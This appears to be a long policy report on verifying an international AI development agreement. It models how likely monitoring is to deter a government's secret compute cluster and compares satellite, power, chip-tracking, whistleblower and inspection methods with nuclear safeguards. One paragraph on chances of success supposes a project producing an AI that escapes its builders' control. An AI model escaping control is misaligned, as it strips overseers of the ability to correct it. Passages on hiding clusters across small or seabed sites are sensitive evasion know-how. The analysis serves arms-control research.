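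Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two broader indices of capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this discrepancy, METR hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

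The Anthropic result has a rival explanation too. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, compares the two companies. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that speedup. Anthropic's models began improving faster by a similar factor in late 2025, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same technique a year later. If so, METR's 80 percent is too high.

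All these data come from companies with enormous numbers of chips, so they are limited evidence about a hidden project. A 1.7-fold acceleration at Anthropic does not mean that a cluster with a fraction of its hardware would speed up as much. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times more productive, partly because productive employees still have to wait for experiments.

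The source of the acceleration matters more to inspectors than its exact size. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the speed-up at Anthropic, though the public report leaves out the supporting evidence. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. Companies may have needed huge clusters to discover the more efficient methods, but somebody who learns of these methods can use them on a small cluster.

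### When better algorithms leak

A hidden project can use published research instead of making its own discoveries. Under *AI 2040*, governments require companies to publish all their AI research, partly to remove the incentive to race for secret breakthroughs. If the published improvements doubled the useful work per chip every year, a project that began with 1/200 of the racing companies' computing power would match their original research capacity in under eight years. If useful work per chip tripled every year, it would take under five.

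To limit this, the AI Futures Project wants permitted progress to come mainly from larger computers and less from better algorithms, since a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data center. The parties would also steer companies towards algorithmic improvements that are harder to copy or use in secret. A huge library of training tasks, for example, is harder to copy than a new model architecture, which fits in a paper, and some methods help only at a very large scale. Publication alone would probably not slow research enough. In a podcast interview, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed that regulation would have to do most of the slowing.

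One critic in the discussion expects researchers to find and publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superhuman AI. Another participant thinks this is unlikely, arguing that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but offers no evidence for that figure. If the critic is right, chip limits would no longer keep anyone from building superhuman AI, and a hidden cluster would be only one of many places where it could appear. Keeping research secret would help against small groups, but if the American and Chinese governments both had access to it, either could still use it in a hidden cluster.

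Theft could shorten T more abruptly than published research could. If American companies build a superhuman AI researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. China might also get the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. A project that starts with stolen weights does not need to repeat the research behind them.

The agreement's start date matters for the same reason. In *AI 2040*, the agreement starts about a year before AI can fully automate coding. If governments waited until AI was already doing most AI research, every party could copy capable AI researchers into a hidden cluster on the first day. T would then cover only the last and probably fastest part of the work.

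### How the agreement itself changes the gain

G measures the advantage over complying, so it depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to build. In *AI 2040*, permitted models keep improving under a rising ceiling until they reach roughly the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and everyone can use them. A hidden project must exceed that ceiling to have anything its rivals lack. Under a complete shutdown, rivals' models stop improving, so even slow progress gives the violator a lead.

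In the discussion, one of the scenario's authors used this point to argue against dismantling the chip industry. The author argued that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under *AI 2040* but might gain much more under a shutdown. By 2040 its algorithms could be ten or a hundred times better than in 2030, and it could be a few years from fully automating AI research while diplomats were still negotiating how to restart. If the shutdown raised the gain from two to ten times the penalty, p* would rise from 67 to 91 percent.

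The participant who had made the proposal drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. In a world without advanced chips and robots, a government with a secret superhuman AI would first have to build factories and drones, and others would notice. The world of *AI 2040* is full of robots and large data centers. A violator there could use its better AI to plan how to seize a few percent of that hardware, and would then have an army and an industrial base almost at once. Larsen mentions a related criticism from Davidson, who worries that the permitted chips could quickly be used for forbidden research if the agreement broke down.

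Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different goals. A government that wants better weapons designs or a commercial lead gains more from cheating under a shutdown, because its rivals have stood still. A government that hopes to dominate the world needs machines for its AI to direct, which it would have under an agreement that permits growth. The author who raised the point said the overall answer was not obvious.

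A government may also fear the AI it would be building. The proposal's defender expected that neither the United States nor China would attempt a hidden project if both were worried enough to accept such a drastic deal. Another participant replied that governments that fear AI will agree on a lower limit, but each will still be tempted to exceed it somewhat. This reply is convincing for small violations, which add little danger, but weaker for a secret attempt at superintelligence, because the violator could lose everything if it lost control of the result.

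### Adding a chance of success

The formula for p* has so far assumed that the project succeeds whenever others fail to find it in time. In reality the research may stall, the chips may fail, or the finished model may bring less power than its builders hoped. Let s be the chance that an undiscovered project succeeds, and suppose that a failed one brings no gain. Cheating is then worth, on average,

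(1 − p)sG − pL − K,

and the required detection probability becomes

p* = (sG − K) / (sG + L).

G now appears only multiplied by s. A 10 percent chance of gaining twenty times the penalty counts the same as a certain gain of twice the penalty, at least for a government that goes by averages. With the project cost K at zero, p* takes these values:

| Chance of success, s | Gain 5 times the penalty | Gain 20 times | Gain 100 times |
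|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 67% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 17% | 50% |

When the gain is twenty times the penalty, moderate doubt about whether the project will succeed has little effect on p*. Halving the chance of success lowers p* only from 95 to 91 percent. Mediocre monitoring is enough only when the doubt is severe, and even a project with a one-in-ten chance of success requires a 67 percent chance of detection.

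The project's cost matters more when success is uncertain. If success is worth $300 billion and has a 10 percent chance, the expected gain is $30 billion. A cluster of 500,000 H100s would cost $16 billion, more than half of that gain, which would cut p* by more than half. With a 5 percent chance of success, the expected gain would be only $15 billion, and the project would not be worth starting even if nobody were looking for it. For a government that expects world dominance, however, $16 billion would hardly matter.

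Some failures are worse than gaining nothing. Suppose a government thinks the project has a 10 percent chance of a gain worth twenty times the penalty and an equal chance of producing an AI that escapes its control, which it considers an equally large loss. The expected gain and loss cancel out, so the government needs no deterring. But its scientists may convince it that they can control the AI, and the detection probability needed to deter it would then return to 67 percent.

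A violator can also choose a more modest goal. Suppose a project would gain only twice the penalty but has an 80 percent chance of working. Its p* is 62 percent, nearly as high as the 67 percent for the long shot at twenty times the penalty. The modest project would probably also finish sooner, giving inspectors less time to find it. An agreement designed only to prevent superintelligence could therefore miss smaller projects that are harder to catch.

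### Which inputs rest on measurement

Analysts know the price and power consumption of AI chips well, and they can estimate how many exist. They can also measure how fast models are improving, but different measures, such as OpenAI's loss data and the capability indices, give different results. The figure of 200 million chips in 2029 is a projection, and the size of the hidden project comes from a model of how many of those chips a government could divert. METR's 80 percent figure is a guess by people who had seen internal data.

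Estimates of how chips affect research speed still rest on judgment, but researchers could improve them by limiting AI research teams to different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. Such experiments can't determine G, which depends on what a particular government would do with a lead and how much it fears falling behind. Deterrence also depends on the government's own estimate of its chance of success. If outsiders know only that the expected gain, sG, is between half and twenty times the penalty, then with K at zero, p* could be anywhere from 33 to 95 percent.

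## Finding the project before it pays off

Monitoring takes time to find a hidden cluster, so the chance of finding one before it pays off depends on how long the project runs. The *detection rate*, h, is the average number of times per year that monitoring would uncover a given project. At a rate of 0.4, discovery takes 2.5 years on average. The *response time*, R, is how long others then take to confirm the discovery, agree on what to do and do it. If the project takes T years from its first detectable step to its goal, monitoring must find it within the first T − R years for the response to come in time.

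With a constant rate, the chance of discovery on any given day is about h/365, however long the project has already gone unnoticed. The chance that it is still hidden after t years is exp(−ht), where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The detection probability is therefore

p = 1 − exp(−h(T − R)) if T is longer than R, and p = 0 otherwise.

A government that would gain four times what it stands to lose has a required detection probability p* of 80 percent. To deter it, h(T − R) must be at least 1.6. If the project takes five years and the response takes one, others have four years to find it. They need a detection rate of about 0.4 a year, or a 33 percent chance of discovery in any one year. If the project takes only eighteen months and the response still takes a year, they have six months. The rate must then be about 3.2 a year, which means finding the project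 in under four months on average. Speeding up the project by a little over three times therefore raises the required detection rate eightfold.

In practice the detection rate would change over time, since a building site is easier to notice than a finished building. The formula still works, because the probability of detection depends only on the total rate over the search period. One year of construction at a rate of 1.0 followed by three years at 0.2 gives the same 80 percent chance of detection as four years at 0.4.

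A blind spot in monitoring reduces the chance of discovery more. Suppose monitoring finds half of all hidden projects at a rate of 0.8 a year and can never find the other half. The average rate is still 0.4, but the chance of discovery within four years is only 48 percent. Repeated searches help only if a later search could find a project that earlier ones missed.

### Why a heavier penalty cannot make up for lost time

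With the project cost at zero, the required rate is

h = ln(1 + G/L) / (T − R),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The gain G and the penalty L appear only inside the logarithm, so even very high stakes raise the required rate fairly slowly. If the gain rises from 4 to 100 times the penalty, the rate has to rise less than threefold. The search period has a much stronger effect, because halving it doubles the required rate. For the government in the example, with a response time of one year, a fifteen-month project calls for discovery within eight weeks on average, and a thirteen-month project for discovery in under three weeks. As T approaches R, the required rate grows without limit.

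A heavier penalty lowers p*, but the violator weighs the penalty by the chance of suffering it. At a detection rate of 0.4 and with one month to search, that chance is about 3 percent, so the penalty would have to be 30 times the gain to deter the violation. If T is no longer than R, the chance is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

This assumes that nobody can punish the violator once the project has succeeded, which is reasonable if success brings a decisive advantage. A government that has won only a commercial lead may still face sanctions, so even slow monitoring can deter it to some extent.

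A faster response helps as much as a longer project would. In the eighteen-month case, cutting the response time from a year to three months lowers the required rate from 3.2 to 1.3. Governments could complete part of the response before any violation, for example by agreeing on what counts as proof.

### What comes before the research

A violator that starts from nothing has to obtain chips and build or convert a site before any research can begin, and monitoring can detect either step. Baker and colleagues suggest that cameras in declared data centers could reveal the removal of chips, while suppliers' records of other specialized components, or social media posts, could point to secret construction. They also suggest checking data centers for hidden rooms through design information verification, a nuclear inspection practice in which inspectors compare a facility with its plans.

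The table shows how the search changes when the violator can skip some of these steps. It assumes a p* of 80 percent and illustrative durations of eighteen months for chips and construction, thirty months for research and one year for the response.

| What the violator starts with | Project time | Time left to find it | Required rate per year | Average time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 3 years | 0.54 | 22 months |
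| A hidden cluster | 2.5 years | 18 months | 1.1 | 11 months |
| A hidden cluster and stolen model weights that save a year | 1.5 years | 6 months | 3.2 | under 4 months |
| The same, under an agreement that starts late, when AI is good enough to save another six months | 1 year | none | no rate is enough | – |

Hardware hidden before the agreement is a realistic worry because no complete inventory exists. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total.

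American negotiators had a similar problem with Soviet mobile missiles before the 1991 START treaty on strategic arms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States did not know how many the Soviet Union had already built and feared that some would stay hidden. The worry faded over fifteen years of inspections, partly because any hidden missiles would by then have been old and poorly maintained. AI chips also age, but an eighteen-month project would finish long before aging reduced the threat.

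A larger cluster is easier to find, but it finishes training sooner, which leaves less time to find it. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s running without interruption would need two years for a training run of 10^27 operations. On the same assumptions, 500,000 would need about a month.

Parshall aims for discovery within two years because a longer training run would be overtaken by a later one with better hardware and methods, so it is not worth starting. The longest worthwhile run is one year divided by the combined yearly growth rate of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Parshall assumes that under an agreement like the MIRI draft, these would grow by 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, which gives about 740 days. At today's rates, with algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, the same rule gives less than nine months.

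The two-year target leaves no time for a response. A 95 percent chance of discovery within two years corresponds to a constant detection rate of 1.5 a year. If the project finishes after exactly two years and others need one year to stop it, they must find it within the first year, and the chance of that is only 78 percent.

### How a pause uses up the time

The time a secret project needs can also shrink while everyone is complying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs twelve months to catch up. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. Both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, so a secret project started after two years would need only 5.74 months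 to close the same gap.

Deterrence takes more monitoring as the catch-up time gets shorter. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it makes the pause not worth starting. Gan presents the inputs as a scenario rather than as estimates.

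The required detection rate rises faster if the response is slow. If stopping the follower took three months, the time left to find its project would fall from nine months at the start of the pause to under three after two years. The required detection rate would more than triple, whereas with an instant response it would only about double. An agreement that also stopped chip production would remove the reason this time shrinks in Gan's model, but better algorithms would also shorten it.

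### The time limits in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has targets for how quickly it should detect a violation. Its 2001 glossary defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The glossary also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb components, and goals for how quickly the IAEA should detect the loss of that material.

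| Missing material | Time to make components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For methods based on measuring material, the agency plans for a detection probability of either 90 percent ("high") or 20 percent ("low"). If the discovery came in time and the project cost nothing, a 90 percent probability would deter a government whose gain is up to nine times its penalty. At 20 percent, the government would be deterred only if its gain were no more than a quarter of the penalty.

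The first row of the table shows that discovery may not come in time. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, objects that a state can make the components in less than one month, while diplomats need more than a month to stop it. Cochran estimates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. For a state that has everything else ready, T is therefore shorter than R, and even daily inspections would not leave enough time for diplomacy.

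An advisory group proposed the IAEA's numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and governments have never agreed on how much they matter. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, observed that many member states had come to care more about being assured that nobody was diverting material than about deterring diversion through early detection. The IAEA's 2022 glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". It also defines detection time more broadly, as the time available to detect a step toward a bomb. That is closer to the T used here, which starts with the first detectable step.

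Inspectors could set similar goals for declared AI chips. If chips disappear from a data center, inspectors should cautiously assume that a secret site is ready to receive them, so the time limit should cover only the remaining work. But AI has no equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium, because nobody knows how many chips are enough.

The IAEA's 90 percent target is for measurements of material at places that inspectors can visit, so it does not apply to undeclared sites either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) calibrates a model of secret nuclear programmes to this figure and infers that monitoring would miss about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment, but the target does not support that inference.

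### Scheduling inspections against a deadline

Game theorists have studied how to time inspections when a late discovery is worthless. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a 2001 article in the European Journal of Operational Research, calls the longest acceptable delay the *critical time*, which corresponds to T − R. In its model, the inspector makes a fixed number of visits in a given period, the other side breaks the rules at most once, and inspections can miss violations and raise false alarms. The article derives the conditions under which an inspection schedule can make violation unprofitable.

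In a related game, the violator has no deadline and wants to stay hidden as long as possible. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) assumes one surprise inspection during the year and a full inventory at the end, neither of which ever misses a violation. If the inspector always came at midyear, a violator could start in January or just after the visit and stay hidden for six months. Choosing the date at random cuts the average time hidden to about 37 percent of the year, or four and a half months. The inspector's best plan never schedules the visit in the last third of the year, because the inventory would soon find the violation anyway.

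A deadline can reverse this advice. If a discovery must come within six months to be useful, a fixed midyear visit catches every violation in time, because the next check is never more than six months away. Under Krieger's random schedule, a violation that starts just before midyear has only about a 31 percent chance of being discovered within six months. When inspections are reliable, regular visits are enough as long as the gap between them is no longer than the time allowed for discovery. The IAEA uses its timeliness goals to set inspection frequency in this way.

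If each visit independently has a 40 percent chance of exposing the violation, inspectors need four visits within the critical time to reach an 80 percent chance of detection. For a critical time of six months, that means a visit about every six weeks. This schedule would suit chip counts at declared data centers, but it doesn't help with undeclared sites, where detection is still better described by the rate h.

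### Breakout time in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked mainly by making T longer. *Breakout time* is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped observing the limits. US officials put Iran's at two to three months before the deal and wanted at least a year. The deal therefore limited Iran to about 5,000 operating centrifuges and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Inspectors were regularly present at the declared plants and would have noticed a breakout quickly, leaving most of the year to respond. For secret plants, where the one-year figure did not apply, the deal relied on other measures, including monitoring centrifuge production.

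An AI agreement could use the same approach by limiting how many chips each party holds and tracking new ones from the factory, so that a violator would start further from its goal. But this margin would not last as long, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the separation work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium to a given level is fixed. If computing power is the only bottleneck and algorithms improve by 50 percent a year, as Parshall assumes they would under an agreement, a breakout time of twelve months falls to eight after one year and to just over five after two. The parties would have to keep lowering the chip limit to preserve the original margin.

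### Effective verification

The American standard for arms control treaties also depends on time. Paul Nitze, who negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation (Ford 2009, *FMCT Verification*). James Baker, then secretary of state, later added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate danger.

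Nitze's condition, like p, concerns a discovery early enough to take away the gain, but it sets no numerical threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service, he spoke of high confidence, "not perfect confidence", when he testified for the missile treaty in 1988. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter time limit for AI, with warning before a violator gains any meaningful advantage, even one that others could still reverse.

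The significance of a violation depends on what everyone else has. Ford argues that if China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, secret material for 30 more would not overturn the balance, whereas in a fully disarmed world the first hidden bomb would matter at once. Likewise, a violator reaches a significant lead sooner under an agreement that keeps everyone else's AI weak.

Nitze's standard is harder to apply to AI once somebody has found the violation. Inspectors who discover forbidden missiles can count them and judge how urgent the danger is. A satellite image of a hidden cluster may show its size and power supply but not how far the research has progressed, so governments would not know whether they had three weeks or three years to respond.

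## How often current methods would find a hidden cluster

Inspectors have not yet searched for a hidden AI cluster under any agreement, so nobody can calculate the detection rate h from experience. Analysts instead estimate how well each kind of monitoring would work. Most of their evidence comes from commercial data centers whose owners did not try to hide them, so it shows how monitoring performs under favorable conditions.

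These estimates depend heavily on cluster size. Koopmanschap and Barten look for the size below which each detection method stops working. They conclude that current methods would find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners did not conceal them, and that smaller sites would be much harder to detect. They think nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They attach no probability to either conclusion, and they warn that what concealment can achieve is very uncertain.

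### Satellite images

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment reveals it from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 megawatts of heat. It would normally use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building may cover just 2,000 square meters. In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual.

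At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units, so an analyst has nothing distinctive to look for. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but their pictures also show only the outside of the building, and a government can close its airspace to them.

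The main test of this reasoning is *Data Center Classifier*, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They do not report how many large sites the sample contained or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers.

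The perfect score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of large sites. If there were only ten, a program that recognizes 74 percent of such sites would still have a 5 percent chance of getting all ten right. If there were a hundred, a program would need to recognize about 97 percent of such sites to have the same chance of a perfect score. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that recognizes half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. They add that more effort, or intelligence agencies' classified methods, might reveal smaller sites.

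Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than finding one in a large country. Epoch AI, which maps big AI data centers from public sources, starts with news reports, company documents and earlier research, then confirms the details with permits and satellite images. It expects some sites to be "so obscure that we won't find news, rumors, or existing databases mentioning them", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It also warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. A site just under 100 megawatts could hold nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents, almost ten times the size above which Clymer's program missed none.

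Epoch AI has traced 15 percent of frontier chips to a building, but it searched only for large sites and used only public information. A government that searched systematically would find more, possibly much more. However, the sites on Epoch AI's map are also the easiest to find, because their owners apply for permits and often announce their plans.

### Electricity records and other signals

Most commercial buildings use less electricity at night, while a data center draws a high and nearly constant load. Ten megawatts of constant demand shows up clearly in a utility's records, but it does not prove that the customer is running AI, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. A one-megawatt load could come from a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

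Electricity records are most useful alongside images. A building that looks like an ordinary warehouse but uses as much power as a small town should be inspected. However, inspectors need the utility's cooperation, and in a country that is cheating, the utility may answer to the government. A site that generates its own power does not appear in grid records.

Intercepting communications is of limited use because the enormous amounts of data that chips exchange during training stay mostly within the site's own network. Vibration and noise sensors could help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten judge them useful for confirmation but not for searching.

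Pictures and electricity records, like most remote methods, show where computing happens but not who uses it or for what. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who its users are.

### Chip and supplier records

Inspectors can also trace where each chip went. Epoch AI has not yet traced 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner. It attributes 1.12 million of them to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

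The limit holds only if the traced chips are where their owners say they are. Even if companies' purchases are fully on record, a government that wants a hidden cluster could take chips from companies on its own territory. One percent of the 15.7 million traced chips would supply a cluster of 157,000. Smugglers also move chips, and Epoch AI estimates that they had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

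Records should work much better for chips made after an agreement begins. The supply chain has so few companies that inspectors could follow each new chip to a monitored data center, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be sufficient today. If they are right, inspectors would need to search only for hardware that already existed when the agreement began.

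The AI Futures Project estimates that two cooperating governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, a far higher share than Epoch AI has found. One reason for the difference is that the governments could demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC, but outside researchers cannot. Astral Codex Ten adds that most chips sit in data centers the size of small cities, which are hard to hide.

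Inspectors with a 98.5 percent chance of finding the average chip may have a lower chance of finding a hidden cluster. A government that hides chips hides them together, so the 1.5 percent that inspectors miss could include every chip in the project. If inspectors instead missed chips at random, they would find almost all of the chips in any large cluster.

### Human sources

A hidden cluster needs people to build it, run it and do research on it, and any of them might reveal it. Insiders can also report what the chips are doing, which satellites can't show.

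The chance that a whistleblower exposes a hidden cluster depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of revealing the project, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 39 percent, and with 50 people it is 5 percent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is illustrative because nobody has measured it for a secret AI project. The true figure would depend on what a whistleblower risks and what other governments offer, such as money or asylum. People also don't decide independently, because a government would choose staff it trusts, and if it chooses well, all of them may stay silent.

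Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so human sources, like images, become less useful as clusters shrink.

### On-site inspection

Giving inspectors permanent access to a declared data center is the method most likely to detect violations there. They can count chips, meter electricity, and rerun a sample of the reported work to see whether the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such access, with a shutdown as the last resort, to prevent violations even when small numbers of chips matter, because inspectors would monitor every chip individually. That is an engineering judgment about a system nobody has yet built at full scale, and it leaves out legal and commercial obstacles.

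Inspectors' chance of finding an undeclared site depends on how many inspections they can make and how many suspicious locations they have to choose from. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the number of on-site inspections per year summed up the disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union over a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Washington asked for seven and Moscow offered three. Suppose seismologists had recorded forty unexplained tremors in a year, one of which was a secret test. Seven random inspections would have had a 17.5 percent chance of reaching the test site, and three would have had a 7.5 percent chance. If better instruments had cut the number of suspicious tremors to ten, the chances would have been 70 and 30 percent.

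Visits to undeclared sites mostly follow up what other methods have found, so they do not add a separate chance of detection. If satellites, records and informants have a 60 percent chance of pointing to the right building, and a visit has an 80 percent chance of confirming the violation, the overall chance is 48 percent. Better leads can therefore matter more than extra inspections. A host that refuses a visit may raise suspicion, but the inspectors will not get the proof they were seeking.

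### Clusters on the seabed

Methods designed to find clusters in ordinary buildings might miss one in an unusual location. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Companies have already put small data centers underwater. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial ones.

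Such a cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. It would release 150 to 200 megawatts of heat, but in most open coastal waters the sea surface would warm by less than its temperature naturally varies. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of its transformers, though probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometers. They would usually have to be inside the host's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so the sound alone would not identify a data center.

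Building the cluster would be much easier to notice. Perhaps only 20 to 30 shipyards could make the steel hulls. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships.

Repair trips would also help reveal a hidden cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. A wealthy state could avoid some repair trips by installing spare equipment, at great expense.

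Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary industrial building than the seabed. They do not estimate an overall probability of detection, but their analysis suggests that inspectors would be likely to detect a seabed cluster during construction and unlikely to detect it afterwards, except during repairs. If a government finished building before monitoring began, inspectors would have missed their best opportunity to find the cluster.

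### Many small sites

A violator might also avoid using a large site. Developers normally put chips close together so that they can exchange data quickly during training, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for a while and then share compressed results over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) used a computer model to estimate what a developer could train if no site had more than 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which the MIRI draft treaty would require registration.

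The hardware for a training run of 10^24 operations, the draft's limit, would cost $1.6 million. A run of 10^25 would cost $31 million and use 34 sites, and a run of 10^26 would cost $3.8 billion and use 4,706. At 10^25 operations, spreading the training across sites costs about three times as much as training in one place. At 10^26, the model would only match one trained with about a fifth as much computing in a single, well-designed cluster.

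These figures become less certain as the runs get larger. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the draft's limit. Rahman's model also extrapolates to as many as 250 times more separate groups of chips than the experiments behind its main assumptions used. The model's conclusion about the lowest threshold is therefore much better supported than its estimate for 10^26 operations.

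Spreading a hidden cluster across many sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they have an independent 1 percent chance of finding each site, they have a 29 percent chance of finding at least one of 34 sites and are almost certain to find at least one of 4,706. Parshall's estimates of how many inspections are needed rely on the same effect.

But finding one site may not expose the whole project. The MIRI draft allows a group of 16 H100-equivalents without registration, and Rahman points out that a regulator may be unable to prove that such a group belongs to a larger cluster. Finding a site counts towards p only if it leads inspectors to enough of the other sites to stop the training.

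Rahman expects little from limiting internet speed or monitoring internet traffic. Chip tracking looks more promising, because a wasteful method needs more chips, so more would be missing from the records. Rahman also recommends whistleblower programs, conventional intelligence work and a registration rule that counts chips' memory as well as their speed, because memory limits how large a model a small site can train.

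Rahman is more confident than Koopmanschap and Barten that large sites would be found, and writes that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data center because its power use and footprint are too big. The difference may come mostly from the sizes they consider, since frontier data centers can be much larger than 100,000 H100-equivalents. The size of cluster that matters will also fall as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a dangerous capability fell by a factor of 1.5 every year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents now would need 10,000 in under six years. If it fell by a factor of three every year, the same drop would take just over two years.

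### Combining the methods

A hidden project has to escape every method used to look for it. If the methods succeed or fail independently, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Suppose that over the time available, satellite images have a 30 percent chance of exposing a certain cluster, electricity records 15 percent, chip records 30 percent and human sources 35 percent. The chance that all four fail is 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.65, or 27 percent, so the combined detection probability is 73 percent. (In terms of detection rates, independent methods simply add up. Two methods with rates of 0.1 and 0.3 per year have a combined rate of 0.4.)

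The real methods are not independent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe images and electricity records as independent because a site that escapes one may still show up in the other. That is true of sites of the same size, but both methods work well for large clusters and badly for small ones. A government's skill at concealment also affects every method, since a government that protects its secrets well will probably be careful with its buildings, chip records and staff.

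In the table below, half of all violators are careless and half are careful. The average for each method is the same as in the example above, and within each group the methods are independent. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Method | Careless violator | Careful violator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Electricity records | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Chip records | 50% | 10% | 30% |
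| Human sources | 55% | 15% | 35% |
| All four combined | 92% | 35% | 63% |

The average chance of detection falls from 73 to 63 percent, but a careful violator has only a 35 percent chance of being detected. A government knows better than the inspectors how careful it can be, so monitoring that seems adequate on average may not deter governments that are good at hiding clusters.

A new method helps most if it fails for different reasons than the others. Adding one with a 20 percent chance of success to the original example raises the total chance of detection from 73 to 78 percent. If the new method works equally well against careful violators, it raises their chance of being caught from 35 to 48 percent. Inspectors who already have good satellite images might therefore gain more from a modest program for defectors than from even better images.

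### Published estimates

Few people have estimated the overall chance of finding a hidden AI project. The existing figures measure different things, and only the first two come from data.

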